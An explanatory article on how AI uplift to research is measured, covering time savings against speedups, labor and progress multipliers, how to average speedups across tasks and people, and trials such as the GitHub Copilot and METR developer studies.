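# Measuring AI uplift to research: time saved, throughput, labor equivalents and progress multipliers

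## The quantities that are called AI uplift

AI uplift is a general term for how much AI adds to people's work. Many people are interested in uplift to AI research itself, because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could start a feedback loop. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic published three figures for the effect of AI on its own work: the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, research staff estimated that their output was about 4 times what it would be without AI, and AI was speeding up the company's overall progress by a factor of less than 2. All three can be true because they measure different quantities.

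The 8x and the 4x appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about the company's progress toward AI that can develop its own successor. The figure below 2x comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a report on a new model's abilities and risks.

### From one task to a better model

A gain from AI starts with a single task. It affects the next AI model only through changes to a person's working week, then to their team's work, and then to the algorithms the team develops. Each of these steps is measured by a different quantity.

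AI uplift starts with a task taking less time, which can be expressed as a time saving or a speedup. The time saving is the fraction of the original time no longer needed. The speedup is the time the task takes without AI divided by the time with AI, so a 2x speedup means the task takes half as long. Neither measure depends on how often the task comes up or whether it was worth doing.

The throughput ratio is output per hour of human working time with AI, divided by output per hour without it. This ratio can differ greatly from the speedup on any one task, because AI speeds up some parts of a job more than others and people tend to give it the tasks it handles best. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used transcripts to estimate the speedup for seven of its technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs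 code on its own). The estimates for January 2026 ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. The analyst who made them treated them as a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly distinguishes "coding uplift", the speedup of software engineers, from uplift to all labor in AI research and development. In summer 2026 one of its forecasters estimated coding uplift at 2x, based partly on an outside estimate of 1.7x for research labor as a whole. The outside estimate is presumably lower because it includes work that AI helps with less.

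A team's uplift can be expressed as an equivalent increase in its speed or size. The serial labor multiplier is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match their current productivity with it. The parallel labor multiplier is how many times more staff of equal skill the team would need instead. Ryan Greenblatt defines both in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in terms of trades that would leave a company indifferent. For the serial multiplier, the company would give up AI in exchange for everyone thinking, writing, coding and getting through meetings several times faster. Adding up individual gains does not give either multiplier, because higher individual output can create new bottlenecks. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck once staff were producing much more code.

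A more productive team improves its algorithms sooner. Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods that gives the same performance for less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives better filtering of training text as one example. The quantity at this step is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. It is usually well below the labor multiplier. Anthropic expects that, other things equal, doubling the pace of progress would take "far more than a doubling" of headcount or hourly productivity, partly because each additional unit of research effort yields less.

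Finally, the overall progress multiplier is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster because of AI assistance. It counts gains from both better algorithms and larger training runs, which multiply together. METR (2025) combines the two in a measure called effective compute. If a later model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Where AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, training runs grow no faster than before, so the overall progress multiplier is smaller than the one for algorithms.

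This explains much of the difference between Anthropic's figures. Lines of code are a raw count of output in one activity, the staff poll covers a person's total output, and the figure below 2x is an overall progress multiplier.

Companies also publish figures on how much AI they use, which are easy to mistake for uplift. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its researchers work with AI, reports that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent's workday might replace a week of human effort or ten minutes of it, so the ratio cannot be converted into a speedup without further evidence. Similarly, Greenblatt argues that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than staff who work ten times as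 fast, depending on how the share of work is counted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track several measures together, since none correlates perfectly with the extent of automation or with its effects.

### What an uplift figure must specify

An uplift figure needs a stated quantity, set of tasks and baseline. If any of these is missing, two people can accept the same figure and still disagree about AI's effect on research.

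Greenblatt tried to interpret the "4×" productivity uplift in Anthropic's system card without knowing which quantity it referred to. If it were a serial labor multiplier, Greenblatt would expect AI to take over coding much sooner, and the median forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to lose one or the other, would move from 4 years away to perhaps 1.3. If 4× instead meant that staff would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, the figure would imply much less. Greenblatt thought a serial labor multiplier of 4× very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the actual multiplier was about 1.55×.

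The same people also give different numbers for different quantities. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that their tasks would have taken 3x as long without AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and METR warns that they may be too high, but that warning applies to both kinds of answer and does not explain the gap.

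One likely explanation is that people change what they do once AI makes some of it cheap. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for some data, which would have taken a long time by hand and does little for the project. The time saved on the dashboard is real, yet the researcher would never have spent that time. In a note on this kind of substitution, METR (2026) therefore separates three measures:

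- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do, with AI, the work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI divided by the value of what they produced without it, each time with their own choice of tasks.

A figure that comes with no set of tasks could be any of these.

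The no-AI baseline is the situation without AI, or with older AI, against which someone measures uplift. Greenblatt's definition of serial labor allows either no AI assistance or only the AI of 2020. Comparing today's staff with staff who lose the newest model but keep last year's would give a smaller number. Comparisons across years are also harder to interpret because staff, projects and other tools change along with the AI. The baseline dates can be inconsistent too. Anthropic compares its 8x figure for code with 2021–2025 in one passage and with 2024 in another, even though output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.

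The essay defines uplift more exactly for the poll, as staff's output on projects they would have worked on regardless, relative to their output with no access to any AI model.

### What a research engineer does in a week

A speedup on one task is hard to translate into a gain in a person's overall productivity, in large part because their job involves many kinds of work. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

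Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations.) Many of the tasks have little to do with writing code, such as watching a training run and correcting it when it goes wrong. In one week, a research engineer might write a test for a new model, fix a bug in its training code, start a batch of experiments, analyze the results of the last batch, and meet with colleagues to decide which idea to test at a larger scale.

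Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers in companies, nonprofits and universities, who described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. Forming hypotheses and planning were vital but seemed to take relatively little time. Coding and debugging took much more, and remained central even for people who had moved into planning and management. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation a model needs to process long texts, and thought that an AI able to do such jobs would automate 60% of the work. Eight interviews are too few to establish an average, but they are useful because researchers in 2024 were mostly getting short snippets of code from chatbots, so their weeks were still close to weeks without AI.

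An activity's time share is the fraction of working time spent on it. Unless stated otherwise, it refers to the period before AI. Kwa (2026), a METR note on what Anthropic's code output implies for its researchers, assumes a time share of one half for coding. That was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when Thomas Kwa asked them, and he reports substantial uncertainty about it.

Labor is also only one of the inputs to research. The other is computing power, or compute, which comes from the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Researchers have to test an idea for a better training method in experiments, and a promising result on a small model may not hold on a large one. Anthropic cites this need to test ideas at scale as a reason productivity gains do not translate one-for-one into faster progress. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour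 instead of a day still needs the chips to run it and has to wait for the run to finish.

More compute can also be mistaken for AI uplift. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August 2026. The company's available compute had also grown significantly, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. According to Greenblatt, if staff worked several times as fast and compute for experiments grew by the same factor, research would speed up by that factor too, but it would speed up by less if only the staff became faster.

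### The example researcher

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, they spend 20 hours on coding and 20 on planning, watching experiments, reading results, writing and meetings. AI then lets them produce 4 times as much code per hour, at the same quality, but doesn't speed up their other work. They still work 40 hours a week and spend half of that time on coding. The baseline for comparison is no AI at all.

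Kwa assumed that coding takes half the week. The factor of 4 is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic and is unrelated to Anthropic's poll. Leaving the other 20 hours unchanged is a simplification, and real laboratories have begun to use AI for more than coding. Between January and August 2026, researchers at OpenAI used agents more in every category of research activity. Use grew notably for technical help and monitoring runs, though high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. The fixed split of the week is also a simplification, since people who can code faster may spend more hours coding, or may move hours from coding to whatever now limits their progress.

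## Percentage of time saved and speedup on a single task

A task that takes 10 hours without AI and 5 hours with it has a time saving of 50% and a speedup of 2x. The two numbers describe the same change, but authors often use the same words for both, such as "faster" or "more productive". The error from confusing them is small when AI saves little time but grows rapidly as the saving approaches 100%.

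### Converting between the two

Let T₀ be the time a task takes without AI and T₁ the time it takes with AI. The time saving s and the speedup r are:

- s = 1 − T₁/T₀
- r = T₀/T₁

From the first line, T₁/T₀ = 1 − s, which is the fraction of the original time that people still need. The speedup is one divided by this fraction, so:

- r = 1/(1 − s)
- s = 1 − 1/r

The conversion is exact for a single task, as long as both times cover the same work to the same standard. T₁ has to include the time spent instructing the AI and checking its output.

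The example researcher produces 4 times as much code per hour with AI. Code that used to take them 8 hours therefore takes 2, so T₁/T₀ is 0.25, the time saving is 75% and the speedup is 4x.

| Time saved | Time for a task that took 60 minutes | Speedup | Work done in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 minutes | 1.25x | 25% more |
| 33% | 40 minutes | 1.5x | 50% more |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2x | 100% more |
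| 67% | 20 minutes | 3x | 200% more |
| 75% | 15 minutes | 4x | 300% more |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5x | 400% more |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 10x | 900% more |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 20x | 1,900% more |
| −19% (19% more time) | 71 minutes | 0.84x | 16% less |

The percentage of extra work done in the same time is always the speedup, r, times the percentage of time saved. At 2x, a 50% saving means 100% more work, and at 10x, a 90% saving means 900% more. A 5% saving means 5.3% more work, so it hardly matters which of the two someone reports.

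The formulas also cover slowdowns, where s is negative. A task that takes 19% more time with AI has a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. Percentage changes in time are not symmetric. After a 20% cut, a task has to take 25% longer to return to its original length. Time saved can't exceed 100%, while a slowdown has no upper limit.

### How 50% of time saved becomes 1.5x or 3x

A 50% time saving is a 2x speedup, but people can mistake it for a 1.5x speedup if they call it "50% faster". *Performance*, a note by an engineer who works on Buck2, a tool for building software, warns that "50% faster" can mean either 1.5 times the speed or half the time. It recommends keeping "faster" for speed and writing "time decreased by X%" for time.

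AI companies' research also uses the ambiguous wording. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) write that Claude "speeds up individual tasks by about 80%". The 80% is the percentage of time saved, so it corresponds to a 5x speedup, not 1.8x.

A 50% time saving can be mistaken for a 3x speedup in two steps. Suppose one person correctly works out that doing a task in half the time is a 2x speedup, and calls it "two times faster". A second person takes this to mean that the speed rose by 200%, and adds the original 100% to get 300%, or 3x. A real 3x speedup would need a time saving of 67%.

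People disagree about whether the second person has made a mistake. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Phrase that Melts My Brain* favors the additive reading, in which "three times more" means four times as much. Gobeski's 2011 linguistics thesis, *Twice Versus Two Times in Phrases of Comparison*, treats "two times taller" and "twice as tall" as roughly synonymous. A language column in the Columbia Journalism Review cites a usage dictionary that says the additive reading is possible but takes a lot of effort to reach.

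Percentages have a clearer rule, but readers don't always know it. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Usage and Grammar* explains that "300 percent of" a cost is three times the cost, while "300 percent more than" it is four times, and advises writers to avoid both. Bill Walsh, an editor at The Washington Post, recommends "three times as much as". For AI uplift, the unambiguous equivalents are "twice as fast" and "half the time".

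The same ambiguities apply to the example researcher, whose coding speedup is 4x. Someone who hears that AI makes the researcher's coding "75% faster" might infer 1.75x, and someone who hears "four times faster" might infer 5x.

### What a 50% productivity boost means

Productivity is output per unit of time, so a 50% productivity boost means producing 1.5 times as much in the same time. Doing the original amount of work would then take 1/1.5 of the original time, which saves 33%.

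In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported an average productivity gain of 50% from using Claude, up from 20% a year earlier. This gain refers to output, since one of the answer options in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The average answer is therefore equivalent to a 1.5x speedup. Mistaking it for a 50% time saving would give 2x.

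Anthropic's summary describes the result as "a 50% productivity boost, a 2-3x increase from this time last year". The 2–3x refers to the size of the boost, which grew from 20% to 50%. Productivity itself rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times its level without Claude, a factor of only 1.25 over the year. All of these figures are the staff's own estimates.

### The 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot

One of the best-known results on AI and programming contains this kind of confusion. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and faster work earned higher pay. Each programmer was timed until their program first passed all 12 automatic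 tests.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average and those without it took 160.89 minutes, a time saving of 55.8%. The speedup is 160.89/71.17, or 2.26x, which means 126% more work in the same time.

Peng and colleagues describe their result as "55.8% faster" and later, when discussing economic growth, as "a 55.8% increase in productivity". The 55.8% is a reduction in time, equivalent to a 126% increase in output per hour, so the second phrase understates the result by more than half. Participants estimated a productivity gain of 35% on average, which Peng and colleagues conclude was too low compared with 55.8%. That comparison is sound if participants meant 35% less time, but if they meant 35% more output, their estimate should be compared with 126%, and the underestimate is much larger.

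In *AI Vastly Improves Productivity for Business Users and Reduces Skill Gaps*, the user-experience researcher Jakob Nielsen correctly converted the Copilot result to 126% more projects per week. He did the same for a trial in which professionals wrote business documents in 17 minutes with ChatGPT and 27 minutes without. That 37% time saving would raise output in a 40-hour week from 88.9 documents to 141.2, an increase of 59%.

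The Copilot trial is now mainly of historical interest. It tested an early tool on a single short exercise, and Peng and colleagues didn't examine code quality. Even so, its 55% figure was the most-repeated productivity number in the literature covered by *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. According to the review, every later study of the question in a broader population found a smaller effect.

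### Why errors grow at high savings

The Copilot result is also much less precise as a speedup than it looks as a percentage. Peng and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% for the time saving, which converts to a speedup of 1.27x to 9.1x.

The upper end stretches so far because the speedup depends on the time that remains, and at high savings very little remains. An error of 5 percentage points in either direction has these effects:

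| Estimated time saving | Range with an error of 5 points | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% to 25% | 1.18x to 1.33x |
| 50% | 45% to 55% | 1.8x to 2.2x |
| 75% | 70% to 80% | 3.3x to 5x |
| 90% | 85% to 95% | 6.7x to 20x |

A small change in the fraction of time saved, s, changes the speedup, r, by about r² times as much. An error of one percentage point in s therefore shifts a 2x speedup by about 0.04 and a 10x speedup by about 1. Larger errors have uneven effects depending on their direction. If s is 90%, lowering it by 5 points reduces the speedup by about 3, while raising it by 5 points increases the speedup by 10.

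Forgetting to count a small amount of time can cause an error of this size. Suppose a task takes 10 hours without AI and someone reports finishing it in 1 hour with AI, a 10x speedup. If they left out half an hour spent checking the result, the true speedup is 6.7x. If they had instead reported 8 hours with AI, the same omission would have raised the speedup from 1.18x to 1.25x.

By contrast, someone who overestimates the time without AI (T₀) by 20% overestimates the speedup by 20%, whether it is 2x or 10x. This error is hard to notice in a percentage, because a speedup of 12x instead of 10x raises the time saving only from 90% to 91.7%. It is also probably common, since people rarely do the same task twice and usually have to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

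How much the uncertainty matters depends on what people do with the saved time. Suppose the example researcher needed only as much code as they used to write in 20 hours a week. This would take 2 hours at 10x and 1 hour at 20x, a difference of one hour a week. If they kept coding for 20 hours, as the example assumes, they would write twice as much code at 20x as at 10x.

### METR's early-2025 trial

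A METR trial shows how far people's impressions of a speedup can be from the measured one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects. They wanted more realistic tasks than the Copilot trial's basic web server, which they thought was unrepresentative of most software development and probably resembled much of AI models' training text.

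The developers had worked on their projects for 5 years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tools, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code.

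They completed 246 tasks, averaging 2 hours each. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, longer code or extra small tasks couldn't pass for higher productivity. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They report every effect as a percentage change in time, which converts as follows:

| | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
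| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI, or a speedup of 0.98x down to 0.72x. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for task difficulty. A simple comparison of average times gives 34% more time with AI, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

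After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had given them a speedup of 1.25, about 1.5 times the actual figure of 0.84. Although they had also been wrong beforehand about whether AI would shorten the tasks, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

Becker and colleagues looked for explanations among 21 features of the trial and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown:

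- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

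Becker and colleagues caution that the evidence on individual causes is only suggestive. They note that their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

Becker and colleagues use "speedup" to mean a percentage reduction in time, which they admit in a footnote is "a mild abuse of language", since a speedup is a change in rate. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers gives the perceived effect in their trial as about 32%, while the original paper gives 24%. These figures are equivalent, because taking 24% less time means working about 32% faster.

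The trial tested the AI tools of February to June 2025, so its 0.84x does not estimate the effect of later tools on developers. METR (2026) considers it likely that developers gained more from AI by early 2026. It reports "a speedup of -18%" for returning participants in a later experiment, meaning that tasks took 18% less time (1.22x), but it regards those data as unreliable.

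## Averaging speedups over many tasks and people

Suppose someone has two tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, the first takes 6 minutes, a speedup of 10x, and the second still takes an hour. Three common ways of averaging these speedups give very different results:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the speedups divided by their number: (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5x.
- The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n speedups, so with two tasks it is the square root: √(10 × 1) = 3.16x.
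- The harmonic mean is the number of speedups divided by the sum of their reciprocals: 2/(1/10 + 1/1) = 1.82x.

The two tasks together take 120 minutes without AI and 66 minutes with it, so the overall speedup is 120/66, or 1.82x. Only the harmonic mean of the two speedups equals this ratio. Someone who planned around the arithmetic mean, 5.5x, would set aside 22 minutes for work that takes 66.

The means move further apart as the first task gets faster. If the first task were sped up 1,000x, the arithmetic mean would be 500.5x and the geometric mean 31.6x. The total time would fall only from 66 minutes to just over 60, and the harmonic mean would stay just below 2x, because the second task would still take an hour.

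### Why the harmonic mean matches total time

The match is exact if each task counts in proportion to the time it took before AI. As before, T₀ is a task's time without AI, T₁ its time with AI and r = T₀/T₁ its speedup. The symbol Σ stands for a sum over all tasks, so the ratio of total times is ΣT₀/ΣT₁. Each task's weight, w, is its share of the total time before AI, or T₀/ΣT₀. The weighted harmonic mean is 1/Σ(w/r), which simplifies as follows:

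- w/r = (T₀/ΣT₀) × (T₁/T₀) = T₁/ΣT₀
- Σ(w/r) = ΣT₁/ΣT₀
- 1/Σ(w/r) = ΣT₀/ΣT₁

Both tasks in the example took an hour before AI, so their weights are equal and the simple harmonic mean is enough.

An arithmetic mean gives the same number if the weights come from the time tasks take with AI. Call this weight v, equal to T₁/ΣT₁:

- v × r = (T₁/ΣT₁) × (T₀/T₁) = T₀/ΣT₁
- Σ(v × r) = ΣT₀/ΣT₁

In the example, the first task takes 6 of the 66 minutes with AI and the second takes 60, so the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. The weighted arithmetic mean is 10 × 1/11 + 1 × 10/11, which is again 1.82x. The simple arithmetic mean of 5.5x would be right only if both tasks took equally long with AI. If each took an hour with AI, the first would have taken 10 hours without it and the second 1 hour, so the ratio of totals would be 11 hours to 2, or 5.5x.

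These rules come from computer engineering, where people average the speedups of test programs on a new machine. John's *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* works through five programs with speedups of 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25. In one version, the programs take 2,000 seconds in total on the old machine and 1,800 on the new one, an overall speedup of only 1.11x, because the program that got slower took half of the original time. With the same five speedups, the overall figure is 1.32x if all programs took equally long on the old machine, and 1.81x if they take equally long on the new one. Calculating an overall speedup therefore requires knowing how long each task took as well as its speedup.

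Averaging percentage time savings and then converting the average to a speedup always gives a harmonic mean of the speedups. In the two-task example, the savings are 90% and 0%, so the average is 45%, which converts to 1.82x. Becker and colleagues used this method to find how much developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had sped them up. They weighted each developer's estimated ratio of times by the number of tasks that developer had completed, and got 20% less time, or 1.25x. Averaging the developers' speedups directly would have given a higher figure, unless all of them had given the same answer.

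### When the tasks change

The two weighted means agree only if they cover the same tasks. People with AI often take on work they would otherwise have skipped, in which case the weights before and after AI come from different sets of tasks.

In its survey of technical workers, METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the website takes 10% of the academic's current working week and AI doesn't speed up anything else. The average speedup, weighted by current hours, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. In a 40-hour week, the website takes 4 hours instead of 120, so the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI.

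This week's work would take 3.9 times as long without AI, but that figure is a poor measure of how much more the academic gets done, since they would never have spent 120 hours on the website. "AI makes 10% of the week 30 times faster" could also mean that the task filled 10% of the week before AI. In that case, the work of the old 40-hour week would now take 36 hours and 8 minutes, a speedup of only 1.11x.

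Estimates based on records of AI use tend to start from how people spend their time now. In its transcript study, METR describes a researcher who spends 4 hours coding with a 4x speedup and 4 hours in meetings with none, and puts the total speedup at 2.5x. This is an arithmetic mean weighted by time with AI, so it measures uplift on new tasks, meaning the mix of work people do now that they have AI. Uplift on old tasks is the harmonic mean weighted by the hours people spent before AI.

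A weighted geometric mean falls between the two. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) discusses Hulten's theorem, an approximation that economists use to estimate the total gain when some activities become more efficient. It weights the logarithm of each speedup by the time spent on that activity before AI, which amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean. This assumes that people do 1% more of an activity when the time it takes falls by 1%, so they keep spending about the same number of hours on it. For the two-task example, the result is 3.16x.

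The choice of formula matters. As METR explains, Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem to estimate Claude's effect on the whole economy. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks 5 times as fast. With these numbers, Hulten's theorem gives a productivity gain of about 17%, while a harmonic mean, which assumes that people keep doing tasks in the old proportions, gives about 10%.

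| Average | Two-task example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, weighted by time before AI | 1.82x | How many times faster people could do their earlier work |
| Arithmetic mean, weighted by time with AI | 1.82x | How many times longer their present work would take without AI |
| Geometric mean, weighted by time before AI | 3.16x | Approximate gain in value if people keep their hours on each activity |
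| Geometric mean, unweighted | 3.16x | The typical factor for one task, whether short or long |
| Arithmetic mean, unweighted | 5.5x | The same as the second row, but only if all tasks now take equally long |

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers argued about these means in the 1980s. They compared machines by running a set of test programs, called benchmarks, and wanted to summarize the results in one number. Many expressed each program's time relative to its time on a reference machine, which produced ratios much like AI speedups. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for such ratios.

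The geometric mean they recommend gives consistent results whichever machine is the reference. Suppose a new machine runs one program 10 times as fast as the old machine and another at a tenth of the speed. The arithmetic mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so the new machine looks about five times as fast. With the new machine as the reference, the ratios are 0.1 and 10, so the old machine looks about five times as fast. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, recommends the geometric mean for this reason.

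In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because a machine should be judged by the total time it needs for a given amount of work. If both programs took an hour on the old machine, the new one would need 6 minutes for the first and 10 hours for the second. The two machines tie by geometric mean, but the new one takes five times as long overall. Smith found a similar case in Fleming and Wallace's own data, where one of three processors was the slowest by average time and the fastest by geometric mean.

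The arithmetic mean of speeds did even worse. In Smith's hypothetical example, one computer runs two equally large programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, while another takes 20 seconds for each. The second computer finishes both programs in about 1/25 of the time, but the first has an average speed ten times as high. Smith advised adding up the times before comparing them with the reference machine. For AI uplift, this means totaling the hours without AI and the hours with AI separately, then dividing the first total by the second.

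That requires knowing which tasks people do and how long each takes. *War of the Benchmark Means* (Mashey, 2004) suggests choosing an average based on how much is known about the workload. If the workload is known, total time is the natural measure. If the programs are only a sample from a larger population, the aim is to estimate how performance ratios are distributed in that population. These ratios often include a few very high values, but their logarithms may follow a normal distribution, in which case the geometric mean describes the middle of the ratios' distribution. A team with good time records knows its workload, while a trial that samples developers' tasks is closer to the sampling case.

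### Why trials analyze the logarithm of time

Researchers usually can't calculate a speedup for any single task in a randomized trial, because each task is done only once, either with AI or without it. They can still estimate an average by using logarithms. The log of a ratio is the difference between two logs, so the average log-ratio equals the average log time with AI minus the average log time without it. Researchers can estimate these two averages from different tasks, as long as the tasks were randomly assigned to the two groups. Exponentiating the difference gives the geometric mean of the ratios.

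Logarithms also suit the data because AI seems more likely to change a task's length by some proportion than by a fixed number of minutes. Task lengths range from minutes to many hours, so a few long tasks could largely determine the result of an analysis of raw hours.

Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks in their trial:

- log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, a measure of difficulty. The numbers α, β and δ come from fitting the equation to the data, and ε is the variation the equation leaves unexplained. AI multiplies the time for a task of given difficulty by e^β. The estimate of 19% more time corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

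Becker and colleagues wanted to know the ratio of average times, which equals the ratio of total times when the number of tasks is the same. They show that e^β equals this ratio if ε is independent of both AI use and the forecast. Roughly, the unexplained variation must be the same with and without AI, and for easy and hard tasks. The condition can fail if AI speeds up some tasks and slows down others. Suppose AI cuts one hour-long task to 30 minutes and stretches another to 2 hours. The geometric mean is unchanged, but the total grows from 120 minutes to 150.

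The difference can be much larger if a few long tasks dominate. Suppose a week contains nine tasks of 1 hour and one of 31 hours:

| | Geometric mean of speedups | Total hours | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the nine short tasks 3x as fast | 2.69x | 40 to 34 | 1.18x |
| AI makes only the long task 3x as fast | 1.12x | 40 to 19.3 | 2.07x |

A log-ratio estimate gives a one-hour task as much weight as a 31-hour one. It can therefore overstate or understate the hours saved, depending on whether AI helps more with short or long tasks.

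In the early-2025 trial, the choice of average probably mattered little. Most of the gap between the raw 34% and the published 19% arises because the AI group's tasks were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group's. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of these forecasts gives about 1.22, close to the published 1.19.

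Tasks missing from the data are a harder problem, because no method of averaging can recover their speedups. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.04x. The confidence interval ran from 15% less time to 9% more. However, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a 10x speedup.

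### Averaging over people

The best way to average survey answers depends partly on how people misjudge their own speedup. They may well err by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so that someone with a true speedup of 2x is as likely to say 4x as 1x. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 1 is 2.5, which is too high, while the geometric mean is 2. METR mentions multiplicative errors as one justification for using the geometric mean in its survey, but it reports medians and says the best statistic isn't obvious. The figure of about 4x from Anthropic's staff poll is a geometric mean.

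Neither the median nor the geometric mean corrects an error that everyone shares. If all respondents overestimate their speedup by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the early-2025 trial did on average, both will be too high by a factor of 1.5.

Medians limit the influence of extreme answers. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and an arithmetic mean of 2.52x. METR examined the answers of seven people in its survey who had put the increase in the value of their work at 10x or more on at least two questions. It could check public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Two other answers seemed suspicious, and two came with too little information to judge. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR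 suspected that the gain was mainly in speed or quantity rather than value.

Some extreme values may be real, however, and then the median is a poor guide to a team's total gain. Suppose four people have an uplift of 1.5x and a fifth has 10x. The median is 1.5x, the geometric mean 2.19x and the arithmetic mean 3.2x. If everyone works the same hours as before and their outputs simply add up, the team's gain is the arithmetic mean weighted by each person's output without AI. That gain is 2.35x if the fifth person used to produce a tenth of the team's output, and 5.75x if they used to produce half.

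The arithmetic mean over people uses weights from before AI, while the arithmetic mean over tasks uses weights from after it. This is because a speedup compares two times for the same work, while a person's uplift compares two amounts of work in the same time. John gives the general rule that, for any ratio A/B, the arithmetic mean should be weighted by B and the harmonic mean by A. B is the time with AI for a speedup and the output without AI for a person's uplift.

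Published surveys rarely include weights for output, and it is unclear how anyone would measure a researcher's share of a laboratory's progress. The choice of whom to count can also change an average. Anthropic's figure for code per person covers everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Kwa notes that the average would fall if salespeople started to code, unless they wrote more than the typical engineer, and would rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa doubts that such a change explains much of the 8x figure.

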